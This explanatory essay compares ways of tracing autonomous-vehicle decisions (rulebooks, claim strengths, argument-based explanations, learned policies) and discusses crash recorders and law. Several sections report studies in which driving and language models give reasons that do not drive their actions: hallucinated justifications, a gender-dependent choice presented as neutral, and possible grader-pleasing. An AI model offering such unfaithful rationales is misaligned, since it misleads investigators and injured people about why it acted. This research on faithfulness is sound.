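A planner can avoid weights by ranking its rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes such a method, which the company nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates some requirement, with 0 for full compliance. A speed-limit rule could count the seconds the car spends above the limit.

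A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between at least some of them. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. When every rule ranks above or below every other, the planner compares two options on the top rule and moves down until it finds a difference. The rule where they differ explains the choice. For example, a car may cross a double line to avoid a collision because the collision rule ranks above the lane rule, and a reader can understand that without any scales.

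Censi and colleagues give an example in which an obstacle blocks the lane and the car has four possible paths.

| Rule | a: blocked | b: pass within lane | c: cross the line | d: cross by a longer route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clearance from obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Blockage ranks highest and path length lowest, while lane keeping and clearance are not ranked against each other. Path a ranks below all the others, and c ranks above d because it is shorter. But b is worse than c on clearance and better on lane keeping, and no higher rule decides between them. Censi and colleagues regard this as useful freedom for developers. The car still has to take one of the paths, and if it takes c, nothing in the published rulebook explains why it rejected b. The reason might be a priority that the manufacturer added, or the order in which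 the software listed the paths. In tests, a planner with clearance ranked first crossed the line, and one with lane keeping ranked first stayed in its lane.

Equal ranking can bring weights back. In another experiment, one rule penalised changing lanes close to an intersection and another penalised sharp turns. The researchers gave both the same rank and merged them into a single rule:

r = ζ + c_τ τ

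Here ζ is the lane-change penalty, τ is the turning penalty, and c_τ is a constant that the developers set. Changing c_τ changed the path, so a trace that named only the merged rule would not show the kind of trade-off that ranking was supposed to avoid. This could happen often in a large rulebook. NuTonomy's software had about 15 rules, but the researchers estimate that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups averaging about 17 rules each.

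Strict ranking also ignores how badly the car breaks a lower rule to satisfy a higher one. Suppose clearance ranks above lane keeping and the required gap is one metre. A car that could stay in its lane with a gap of 99 cm would instead spend six seconds on the wrong side of the line to gain one centimetre. The trace would list clearance as the reason, just as it would if the gap had been 20 cm, so readers also need to know the size of the difference.

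Ignoring small differences doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the planner treats gaps as equal if they differ by less than 5 cm, and it has three paths with gaps of 90, 94 and 98 cm. The wider the gap, the longer the path spends over the line. The 90 cm path therefore beats the 94 cm path on lane keeping, and the 94 cm path beats the 98 cm path. But the 98 cm path beats the 90 cm path on clearance, so no path is best. Rounding every gap to a fixed step avoids this cycle, but then a one-millimetre change can move a gap to the next step and change the choice.

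One experiment shows how a ranking can expose a questionable priority. Two vehicles seemed to appear about 12 metres in front of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, too close for it to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike and scored them by impact speed, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because this path gave it more distance to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit a wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. The trace would show that the developers had ranked fault above impact speed, and an injured person could challenge that priority. Censi and colleagues think regulators, not engineers, should set priorities for safety and liability after a public debate.

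### Claims of graded strength

An injured person cannot tell directly from risk costs and ranked rules how much she counted. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) base their Ethical Valence Theory on the claims that people around the car have on it. A road user's claim is stronger if, for example, that person would suffer a worse injury. The vehicle estimates how each option would affect each person and responds to the claims according to their strength. Designers choose a moral profile in advance to settle conflicts between claims.

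Suppose a car can't stop in time. If it continues, it will hit a cyclist, whose expected harm is 0.6. If it steers into a wall, its passenger's expected harm is 0.5. Under a profile that follows the strongest claim, the car hits the wall. Evans and colleagues also allow for a passenger's expectation that her own car will favour her, as one factor among others. If the designers raised her claim by half, to 0.75, the car would hit the cyclist. The trace would show both claims before and after the adjustment, so the cyclist's family could see that the car hit him because the designers had favoured the passenger.

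This becomes less clear when more people are involved. Evans and colleagues want the vehicle to satisfy as many claims as possible, but they also describe acting on the strongest claim as what it "most ought" to do. These aims conflict if two passengers have claims of 0.5 each and one cyclist has a claim of 0.6. The three claims alone could not explain either choice, so a trace would also have to include the rule for combining them.

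Claims may also be missing from traces of ordinary driving. In their 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues argue that a vehicle can normally satisfy everyone's claim to safety, so claims conflict only in abnormal conditions such as an inevitable collision or a risky manoeuvre. Their argument leaves out cases like Goodall's car, which slightly increases the risk to small cars whenever it moves away from a truck. If the software compares claims only in emergencies, it will have no record of that choice.

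The same chapter argues that the vehicle does not deliberate about morality. The researchers imagine a coffee machine that spontaneously serves young men but never old women. People would rightly see discrimination, even though the machine has no concept of age or gender. Anyone tracing the vehicle's claims should therefore attribute the moral profile to the people who chose it, since the software only applies their numbers.

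### Explanations as arguments

An explanation can also take the form of an argument that has to defeat objections. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) applies this to a robot that assists an elderly person. The robot first reduces its situation to yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has refused medication. A decision tree then rates how far each action would satisfy or violate seven duties. Finally, the robot ranks the actions using a principle that a program derived from ethicists' judgements about pairs of actions.

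Each clause of the principle sets minimum differences between two actions on the relevant duties. Under one clause, for example, a car might wait rather than pass if waiting is at least two points better on harm and no more than three points worse on delay. Liao and colleagues turn this implicit knowledge into arguments for and against each action. The arguments that survive every attack justify the chosen action, and the defeated ones explain why the robot rejected the alternatives. An injured cyclist could see which clause counted against her and ask whether the ethicists had considered a case like hers. But if the decision tree had underrated the harm of passing, the argument could be valid and still rest on a false premise.

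Liao and colleagues cite research in which justifications changed users' attitudes to a system more than other kinds of explanation did. Whether or not they change users' attitudes, the arguments in their own work could be faithful because they come from the principle that the robot uses to choose.

Yu and Lu (2024), in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, apply a similar method to the legal decisions of vehicle designers. They use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, so that the code preserves the difference between what a vehicle must do and what it may do. They link each norm to a legal or ethical principle, and when two norms conflict, the one with the higher-ranked principle takes precedence. In one of their examples, the law protects a driver ahead of a pet dog because it treats the dog as property.

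They want an explanation to give the reasons for choosing an action and rejecting the alternatives, the principles behind the choice, and what is obligatory or optional. They also warn against relying only on statistical probabilities, which they think will not win trust in a new technology. An injured cyclist would probably find such an explanation easier to discuss than a risk cost of 0.0165. But the explanation concerns a decision that designers made before the car was on the road. If the car's planner used some other method, presenting the argument as the cause of the crash would be a rationalisation.

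### Scoring a path by people's reasons

Suryana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, propose scoring trajectories by how well they match the reasons of the people affected:

S(T) = B(w) Σ w_i S_i(T)

S_i(T) is how well trajectory T suits person i, averaged over time, and w_i is that person's weight. The factor B(w) penalises unequal weights and falls to zero if anyone's weight is zero. It is meant to ensure that nobody's reasons are ignored, but it is the same for every trajectory, so once all the weights are set above zero, it cannot change which trajectory scores highest.

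The method was tested on a car behind a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h, on a road where overtaking is illegal. A policymaker wanted the car to keep to its lane, the driver wanted to save time, and the cyclist wanted safety and comfort. The car could follow the cyclist or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and following scored lowest.

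This result is surprising for a method that includes the cyclist's safety. One likely reason is that the formula penalises long following as uncomfortable for the cyclist, while coming a metre closer than her safety threshold lowers her safety score by only 18%. Averaging over the whole trajectory then reduces the effect of the few seconds of danger. The Munich planner avoids this by using the highest risk at any moment. The Delft researchers also intend their method to evaluate trajectories from other planners, so a high score may justify a path without being the reason the car took it.

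These designs would give an injured cyclist very different accounts of the same pass.

| Design | What she would learn | What she would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Munich planner | The risk to each person, and which principle favoured the pass | How accurate the risks were, and why the weights and γ had their values |
| Rulebook | The highest-ranked rule that separated the paths | The size of the difference, and any added rankings or merged rules |
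| Ethical Valence Theory | Whose claim was stronger than hers | How the designers adjusted and combined the claims |
| Explanation by argument | Which norm or duty counted against her, and why | Whether the planner used the argument, and whether its premises were true |
| Reason-based scoring | How well the pass suited each person's reasons | What the average concealed, and whether the score influenced the choice |

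The Munich planner would give her the most detail, because it calculates every person's risk on every path it compares. But she would probably need an expert to interpret that detail, whereas she could dispute a rulebook's priorities herself. Designers could combine these advantages by publishing the deciding rule, the size of the difference and the risk to each person, as long as the planner had used all three to make its choice.

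## Explaining a learned driving policy

After a crash, an analyst can compare the numbers left by a planner that scores its options, but a learned policy leaves no such numbers. A neural network's "weights" are the strengths of its internal connections, not the importance it gives to each attribute. Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that Nvidia released in 2026, has about 10 billion of these weights, and each affects many choices.

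Alpamayo-1.5 is a vision-language-action model: it takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a trajectory. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a large vision-language model for reasoning and a much smaller network for predicting the path. The text makes these models look easier to explain than older networks. The evidence on whether the text does explain them comes from models that researchers could run or train themselves. Commercial cars may use different software, so the findings show how explanations can fail but not how often they fail on public roads.

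### Weights used only in training

The ethical formula that Li and Okhrin used in training does have weights, on three of the terms in the Munich planner:

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M

The terms again stand for average risk, inequality of risk and the worst possible harm. The Munich planner calculates its cost function on the road, but Li and Okhrin's program does so only during training, in a simulator that uses recorded traffic, and uses the result to adjust a neural network. The trained network turns the positions and speeds of the surrounding traffic into a target speed and position without multiplying any risk by w_E.

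If an engineer raised w_E from 1 to 5 in the Munich planner, the car could choose a different path at the next time step. The same change to Li and Okhrin's formula would not affect the car until someone retrained the network.

Even in training, these weights do not fix the trade-off between risk and progress. A separate reward covers speed, progress, smoothness and collisions, with a penalty of 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle. Training then looks for a policy π that solves

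max_π min_λ≥0 [R(π) − λ(D(π) − η)]

Here R(π) is the policy's expected total reward, D(π) is its expected total ethical cost, and η is the limit on that cost. The multiplier λ rises when the cost exceeds the limit and falls when it does not. It therefore determines how heavily ethical cost counts against reward, but the training algorithm sets it, not a designer. The limit applies to an average over many drives, so a policy could stay within it and still pass one cyclist far too closely, as long as its ethical cost was low enough elsewhere.

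The network may also fail to learn what the formula rewards. Li and Okhrin found that the ethical cost was usually close to zero, with occasional spikes, so they made the network learn from the rare risky moments more often. The network's input covers eight surrounding vehicles but only four pedestrians or cyclists. If six people were crossing in front of the car, the network would have no information about two of them, even though the training formula is meant to cover all road users.

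Training weights still show what the developers were trying to achieve, and a regulator could reasonably object to a formula that ignored cyclists. But after a crash, the statement "the car gives equality a weight of 0.3" would describe the developers' aim rather than the car's decision.

### Weights fitted to behaviour

An analyst can also fit weights to a network's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods, LIME and SHAP, as simple models that learn to predict a complicated model's behaviour around a particular input. They might show, for example, that in one scene the car slows by 2 km/h for each metre closer a cyclist is. This would help an engineer predict what the car would do in a similar scene, but it might not reveal why.

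Suppose a network slows the car whenever it detects the white stripes of a crosswalk. In all of the analyst's test scenes, anyone on foot is at a crosswalk, so a formula with a heavy weight on pedestrian risk predicts every slowdown correctly. But the stripes cause the slowdowns, so the car will not slow for someone who crosses elsewhere.

Changing the attributes independently would expose this mistake. Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025) did so with five language models in *Where is morality on wheels?* They described a car with failed brakes and asked each model whether it should hit a barrier, killing its passengers, or continue into a group of pedestrians. The 13,122 scenarios covered every combination of the chosen group sizes, ages, genders, risks of death, and legal or illegal crossing by the pedestrians.

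GPT-4o Mini and Mistral-Large always saved the pedestrians. Nobody can infer weights from such answers, because any formula that gives pedestrians enough weight fits those answers equally well. The choices of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, varied enough for the researchers to fit a logit model, the method used to estimate the Utrecht weights. They also fitted a decision tree, which sorts scenarios using a series of yes-or-no questions.

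In the logit model, GPT-4 was significantly less likely to hit the pedestrians if more of them were young, but in the decision tree the same attribute had an importance of 0.000. Both models were fitted to the same answers, but the logit model adds up effects while the tree splits the scenarios at thresholds. Someone reporting whether the pedestrians' age influenced GPT-4 could therefore choose either result.

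Because the researchers varied the attributes independently, differences in GPT-4's choices are good evidence that the descriptions affected them, but not that GPT-4 calculated a weighted sum with a coefficient of −0.596 for young pedestrians. One coefficient seems to have the wrong sign. As the paper describes its data, GPT-4 was more willing to hit pedestrians who were crossing legally, though the labels may have been reversed. With a written goal function, an engineer could settle the question by reading the code.

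### Highlighted regions and missing objects

Some explanation tools mark the parts of a camera image that most affected the network's output. One technique calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the image accordingly. If a car braked and the tool highlighted a billboard, engineers would have good reason to investigate.

The colours show where the network is sensitive but not how it uses the information. A bright patch over a pedestrian could mean that the car braked to protect her or that it steered towards the gap beside her. The patch also does not show how long the car would delay its trip to reduce her risk.

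A highlighted object may not even be a reason for the car's current action. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car going through a green light, with a pedestrian by the crosswalk and a parked car on the shoulder. The light is a reason for the car to proceed. The pedestrian does not affect the car yet, but she would if she stepped out. The parked car has no plausible effect. An image with all three highlighted would not show these differences.

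Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 questions about such distinctions. The best model got 70.6% right, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and four did worse than guessing. The ten driving models tended to treat prominent but irrelevant objects as causes, so their written reasons could have the same weakness as a highlighted image.

Removing an object is a better test than highlighting it. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased objects given as reasons in the outputs of three driving models, along with the objects' shadows and reflections, and ran the models again. The missing objects no longer appeared in the new texts, so the stated reasons responded to what the cameras showed. But the paths did not always follow the new texts. With Alpamayo-1.5, the stated manoeuvre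 sometimes changed while the path stayed almost the same.

### Captions written after the action

A captioning model takes a scene and the car's action as input and generates a reason for the action. The captions can help a passenger follow what is happening, and developers also use them to train driving models to give reasons. Huang and colleagues suspected that a model given the car's path will generate a justification for that path instead of inferring what the scene required.

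An annotating model wrote reasons both with and without access to the path the car actually took, and people rated the results. With the path visible, 50.0% of the texts contained severe hallucinations, compared with 29.0% when it was hidden. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the texts written without the path 60.5% of the time and the others 24.0%. One text justified a turn by citing a mandatory-turn sign that did not exist. Access to the path lowered the quality of the texts most in scenes where the cause was hard to work out, which is also where an investigator would most need a reliable explanation.

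Hiding the path makes captions more accurate, but even a perfect caption is only a justification, because the model that writes it is not driving the car. A driving model that learns from such captions could also learn to justify its actions by citing signs that don't exist.

Huang and colleagues' solution was to make a model commit to a decision before it saw a list of possible paths, then choose the path that matched. They trained one version this way and another that saw the list from the start, rewarding both only for the correct choice. On 500 difficult scenes, the first version chose the recorded path 76.4% of the time and the second 61.1%. Deciding first helped the model choose the right path, but this does not prove that it chose for the reasons it gave.

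### Reasoning text written before the action

Text that a model writes before acting could at least influence the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves a model's driving from reasoning that reflects how it chose. They call a text mechanistically faithful if the scene affects the action only through the text. For the last step of the text, such as "turn right", this means

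P(a | do(z = z′), o) = P(a | z′)

Here o is what the model observes, a is its action and z is the last step. The expression do(z = z′) means that a researcher overwrites that step with z′. If the researcher replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the model must turn right, and the camera images must not shift its action back towards the original path.

Few driving models could meet this definition. "Turn right" does not specify how sharply to turn or where the kerb is, so the network has to take those details from the images. Meeting the definition could also be dangerous. If someone replaced "stop for the pedestrian" with "the road is clear", a perfectly faithful model would drive on even though its cameras still showed the pedestrian. Most people would want the car to act on the camera images instead, but then the text would no longer fully explain what the car did.

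Manalu and colleagues measured how much a driving model's text influences its path. They edited the text that a model had produced for a scene and had the same model calculate a new path. Because any rewording can change a network's output slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, then compared the remaining effect with that of blanking the model's cameras. They also checked how often the original path matched the direction, left or right, given in the original text. The table gives results for three models on the same set of real driving events, with the effects of the edits as percentages of the effect of blanking the cameras.

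| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Path matched stated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA's text predicted its direction well but had little effect on it. Deleting the text affected the path more than changing the decision it stated, so the model seems to depend on having some text but little on what the text means. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the words "turn left" and the left turn, without the words causing the turn.

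With Alpamayo-1.5, the text influenced the path more but predicted it less well. Rewriting the decision moved the path an average of 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing it did. Deleting the text had almost exactly the same effect as paraphrasing it, so the model could apparently find its path without the stated reason. The path also matched the stated direction less than half the time, which is no better than chance.

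These results may make Alpamayo-1.5 look worse than it is. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, whereas switching from a left nudge to a right nudge might move a path by only a metre. The researchers also judged direction by where the path ended. On a road that bends to the right, a car could move left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it started.

In a fourth model, ORION, rewriting the decision had no measurable effect beyond that of a paraphrase. Its planner receives an internal signal from the language model instead of the written words. The researchers left out another model, OmniDrive, because its planner does not use the reasoning at all, so the design alone shows that the text cannot have caused the path.

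Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo-1.5's text with contradictory reasons in a single scene and found that its path stayed the same. The text may matter in some scenes and not in others, so this result is consistent with Manalu and colleagues' average. Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.1) across their 13 models between trajectory error and accuracy on causal questions. A model can therefore predict paths well and explain scenes badly. However, comparing models cannot show whether any one of them acts on its own text.

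Manalu and colleagues also discuss an earlier study by Song and co-workers, who trained driving models with and without written reasoning. The models still planned well without the reasoning, or even without camera images, but planned worse without the other information they received as text. Song and co-workers proposed that reasoning is a by-product of planning, not a cause of it. Their experiment showed that a model can learn to plan without reasoning, whereas Manalu and colleagues tested whether a model that does produce reasoning follows it.

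### Training for consistent text

A driving model may drive better without giving better reasons. On 200 samples, Foutter and colleagues compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The later version's lateral position improved most reliably when its text was also better. But its paths often improved when the text had not, and sometimes when the earlier version had the better text. The researchers call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive.

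They then trained their own planner to give more consistent reasons. Its text describes the scene, justifies a move and names a manoeuvre. A second model, called Pinocchio, checks whether the description fits the scene, whether each later step follows from the one before, and whether the final path matches both the manoeuvre and the justification. Training rewards the planner for passing these checks and for producing an accurate path.

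The researchers trained the planner on American driving and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Its output was consistent throughout in 61.4% of cases, compared with 57.5% for a planner rewarded for reasoning like an expert's and 43.4% for one rewarded only for its path. These differences are about 4 and 18 percentage points of consistency, which the paper's abstract reports as improvements in faithfulness of 4% and 18%. The new planner's path error was about 4% higher than that of the planner rewarded only for its path.

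Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers measured it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the labels used to train Pinocchio and also graded the results, so the planner may have learned to write output that Gemini grades well. Gemini was a reasonable judge, agreeing with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the check. But people would have to grade the trained planner's output to rule out this effect.

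The researchers also added hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and wrong-way vehicles to images of 66 scenes. Their planner reacted suitably and gave the hazard as its reason in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. They claim a 1.6-fold improvement from this result, but that is about five scenes compared with three. The difference was larger for the paths alone, with suitable reactions in 31.8% of scenes against 15.4%. But in most scenes where the new planner's path was suitable, its text did not correctly explain why.

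Foutter and colleagues stress that consistency is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness but does not prove it. A model could write flawless reasons and still calculate its path without using them. Training for consistency might make this harder to detect. When a model writes that it will slow down and then speeds up, as one of theirs did, the explanation is plainly wrong. If training removes such contradictions without making the model use its text, the remaining rationalisations will be more convincing.

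### Explanations that predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues give a more favourable picture of language models' explanations. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and traffic dilemmas, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Other models then predicted its answer to a slightly different question, both with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the benefit as

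(A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A is the share of correct predictions. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it provides 30% of the possible improvement.

Every model's explanations provided between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. They helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about the model's behaviour that an outsider could not guess from the answer.

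But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Although it had cited a neutral principle, its choice apparently depended on gender, which German guidelines forbid a car to consider in an unavoidable accident.

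These tests used written questions with two possible answers, so the percentages may not apply to a car choosing a path from camera images. A regulator could still adapt the method by asking people to read a car's explanations and predict what it would do if a cyclist were a metre further away. If the explanations consistently improved their predictions, they would be useful even without proof that the text caused the action. An investigator studying a single crash would have a harder task, because they could not tell from a good average whether that particular explanation was misleading.

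### Keeping the trade-off out of the network

A hybrid system avoids many of these problems by using neural networks only to recognise objects and predict their movements. A separate program then compares the options using explicit rules and a goal function. The system uses networks for recognition because nobody can write rules that reliably recognise a cyclist from millions of pixels, but designers can specify in a formula how much the cyclist's risk should count.

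The formula is also easier to correct. If regulators decided that a car gave too little weight to cyclists, engineers could change a number and check the effect. With a learned policy, they would have to change the training data or the reward and hope that the network learned the right behavior without losing others. A hybrid also separates responsibilities, since developers can answer for how well the car perceives and plans while public authorities review the goal function. But experts have to write down and maintain a lot of knowledge about traffic, which is expensive and prone to error.

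GAIA-1, a model from the British company Wayve, generates video by predicting the next images from earlier images, text and the car's actions. It does not decide how to drive, though it is sometimes cited in this debate as an example of a car that drives by deep learning alone. A hybrid could use a similar model to predict the results of each option and a formula to do the scoring.

The usefulness of a trace depends on which part of the system makes the trade-off. The Munich planner is a hybrid in which a neural network predicts where people will go and a formula compares the risks. Li and Okhrin's system also combines a network with conventional software, but its network makes the trade-off by setting how fast to drive and how far to move over. Ordinary equations then turn those outputs into a smooth path. An engineer could use the equations to explain every movement of the steering wheel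 and still not know why the car passed so close to a cyclist.

One objection is that a hybrid's formula still depends on networks that nobody can fully explain, as the misclassification of Elaine Herzberg shows. Those networks can also contain their own trade-offs. Suppose the perception software reports a pedestrian only when it is at least 50% confident. Raising the threshold would prevent some unnecessary braking but cause the software to miss more people, so whoever sets it is balancing comfort against safety. A trace of the goal function would not include that decision, although the developers could publish the threshold and error rates.

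Another objection is that safety may matter more than explanation. Suppose a learned policy seriously injured 8 people per 100 million kilometres and a hybrid seriously injured 10. Choosing the hybrid would mean 20 more serious injuries over a billion kilometres, and it would be hard to justify them to the people hurt on the grounds that engineers could explain the crashes. If the difference were real and lasting, it would be a strong argument for the learned policy.

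Total injuries would not be enough to judge a policy, because it could injure fewer people overall but more cyclists. Regulators could detect that from crash statistics without a reasoning trace, but only after enough cyclists had been hurt. With an explicit formula, they could check for such an imbalance before the car was on the road. Crash statistics may also become outdated when a manufacturer retrains its network. The 2026 driving studies do not show which design is safer, because they examined models' texts and predicted paths and did not count crashes.

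Developers could combine the two by letting a learned policy propose several paths and a goal function choose among them. But if every proposed path passed the cyclist with half a metre to spare, the goal function could only choose between nearly identical risks, because the learned policy would already have determined how close the vehicle came to her.

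## The records a trace needs, and the laws that require them

A planner that scores its options calculates the numbers a trace needs but overwrites them several times a second. If the car doesn't store them, then after a crash the manufacturer can only regenerate them. The main laws on vehicle recorders do not yet require cars to store them.

### What to store

Suppose a car clips a cyclist's handlebar while overtaking her. The car had weighted harm at 0.6 and time at 0.4, so passing scored 0.82 and waiting scored 0.73. The table shows an invented log of the moment when the car chose to pass.

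| Item | Entry | Question that nobody could answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Planning began at 14:03:07.40, using a camera image from 14:03:07.28 | Was the planner working from an outdated picture? |
| Perceived scene | Cyclist (96% confidence), 11 m ahead, moving at 5.0 ± 0.8 m/s | Had the software recognised her, and how sure was it of her speed? |
| Options | Pass now; wait behind | Did the planner ever consider waiting? |
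| Attribute values | Pass: harm 0.70, time 1.00. Wait: harm 0.95, time 0.40 | Did the car underestimate the danger or accept it? |
| Weights and scales | Harm 0.6, reaching the worst score at a 1% risk of serious injury; time 0.4, reaching it at a 10-second delay | How much danger would the car accept to save a second? |
| Software version | Planner 8.2.1, perception 5.4.0 | Are other cars likely to do the same? |
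| Random seed | 48213 | Would a rerun generate the same options? |
| Command sent | Steer 2.1° left, accelerate at 0.6 m/s² | Did the car do what the planner chose? |

The random seed matters because some planners generate candidate paths at random, and this number determines the whole sequence. The log may also need to record which set of weights the car was using and whether an emergency brake overrode the planner.

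An investigator could partly make up for some gaps. If the weights were missing, the fact that passing won would still show that

0.70w_h + 1.00w_t > 0.95w_h + 0.40w_t

where w_h is the weight on harm and w_t the weight on time. If the two add up to 1, w_h must have been below about 0.71. That would fit a car that only just preferred to pass, and also one that hardly counted harm at all. With the weights and linear scales, the investigator could work out that the car would accept an extra 1-in-1,500 chance of seriously injuring the cyclist to save one second.

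Options missing from the record are harder to recover. If the car saved only the path it took, nobody could tell whether it had rejected the option of waiting because of its weights or had never generated that option because of a planner fault.

### Running the choice again

Anyone could check the totals in this log by hand, but would have to take the scores on trust. To check how the car computed a harm score of 0.70, engineers would have to run the recorded sensor data through the same software again. They could also change one input at a time, as a counterfactual test requires.

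A replay can differ from the original run even with the right data and software. Neural networks usually run on processors that add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions may vary. The order can change the total because computers round their results. A computer that kept only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, so adding 4 twice would still give 1,000. Adding the two fours first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep many more digits, so the differences are usually tiny, but even a tiny difference could change the choice near the Utrecht goal function's threshold for severe injuries.

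The programs in a car also send each other messages, and a busy processor may deliver one late or drop it. The planner then uses the previous message. A laboratory computer may process every camera image on time, so in the replay the planner could receive data about the cyclist a tenth of a second earlier than it did on the road. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in that time. The log therefore has to show which image the planner used as well as when the camera took it.

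Manufacturers also update software remotely, and an entry such as "perception 5.4.0" is of little use if nobody kept a copy of that version. Wijbenga, Linden and colleagues (2025) examine the UN regulation on software updates in *D6.3 Lessons learned and policy recommendations*, a report from an EU-funded project on AI in vehicles. The regulation requires manufacturers to identify the systems that an update could affect, but not to analyse how the update might change an intelligent system's behaviour. Wijbenga, Linden and colleagues also list tools that track data and models by version, which could help a manufacturer restore the network that was driving.

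Engineers can detect a faulty replay if the car also stored its original results. If the replay's scores and commands match the log at every step, probably nothing important is missing from the records. If the replay gives overtaking a harm score of 0.78 where the log has 0.70, it has not reproduced the original run, even though the car would overtake in both.

Counterfactual replays also can't rely on the recorded images once the car's movements change. If engineers change the weights and the car waits instead of passing, a second later it would be somewhere else on the road, and its cameras would have seen something different. From then on, the engineers need a simulator, which relies on assumptions about how the cyclist would have reacted.

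### The ethical black box

In 2017, the researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that it would also store something an ordinary recorder does not, the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning in the moments before an accident, so that an investigator could discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. The paper calls for a single mandatory standard for driverless cars.

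*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Each record has a date and time and can contain motor commands, sensor readings, camera images and a code for the robot's decision with a reason. In one example, a wheeled robot turns left and records the reason "obstacle detected". Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

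The draft would need changes before it could support a trace of a car's choice. The decision code and the reason are optional, and the draft has no standard fields for rejected options or weights. Manufacturers could add their own fields for these, but each might do so differently. The suggested default is to record movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. The software in Tempe could reclassify a pedestrian more than once in that interval. The draft also protects each record with a non-cryptographic checksum, a number calculated from the record's contents. This would reveal accidental damage, but someone who altered a record could recalculate the number. The draft's examples come from small robots, and it reports no trial in a car.

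A reason field can also seem to explain a choice when it doesn't. A programmer could attach "obstacle detected" to every left turn in advance, and the robot would record those words even when something else had caused the turn. Stored scores and weights are better evidence because a reader can check whether they lead to the recorded choice.

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe a draft standard on transparency from the engineering association IEEE. The draft treats transparency as something testers can measure, with separate scales from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for five groups, including users, accident investigators and lawyers. A car that answers its passengers' questions well could therefore score high on the scale for users and low on the one for investigators. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, which introduces the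 final version, IEEE 7001-2021, says that data from existing recorders showed "only what went wrong, not why". The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes it binding.

### What the law requires

The table compares the main recording and reporting rules as they stood in October 2026.

| Rule | Status | Data it covers | Reasons for a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 160 (event data recorders) | In force | Speed, braking and similar data around a crash | No |
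| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | In force | Who was in control, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres | No |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 (automated driving systems) | Not yet in force | Events, plus motion and sensor information around a crash | No, but part of the perceived scene |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (fully automated vehicles) | In force | Events such as activation, emergency manoeuvres and collisions | No |
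| German Road Traffic Act | In force | Position, speed, software status, outside commands and other data | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Not fully in force | Largely left to regulations | Regulations could require them |
| US crash reporting | Under renewal | Circumstances of a crash and use of automation | Only if the company mentions them |

An event data recorder stores data from a few seconds around a crash. The UN rule on these recorders in cars and vans, as published by EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, does not cover the location, the driver's details, or the date and time. Investigators can use the recorder to learn how hard a car braked, but they need other evidence to establish when and where the crash happened.

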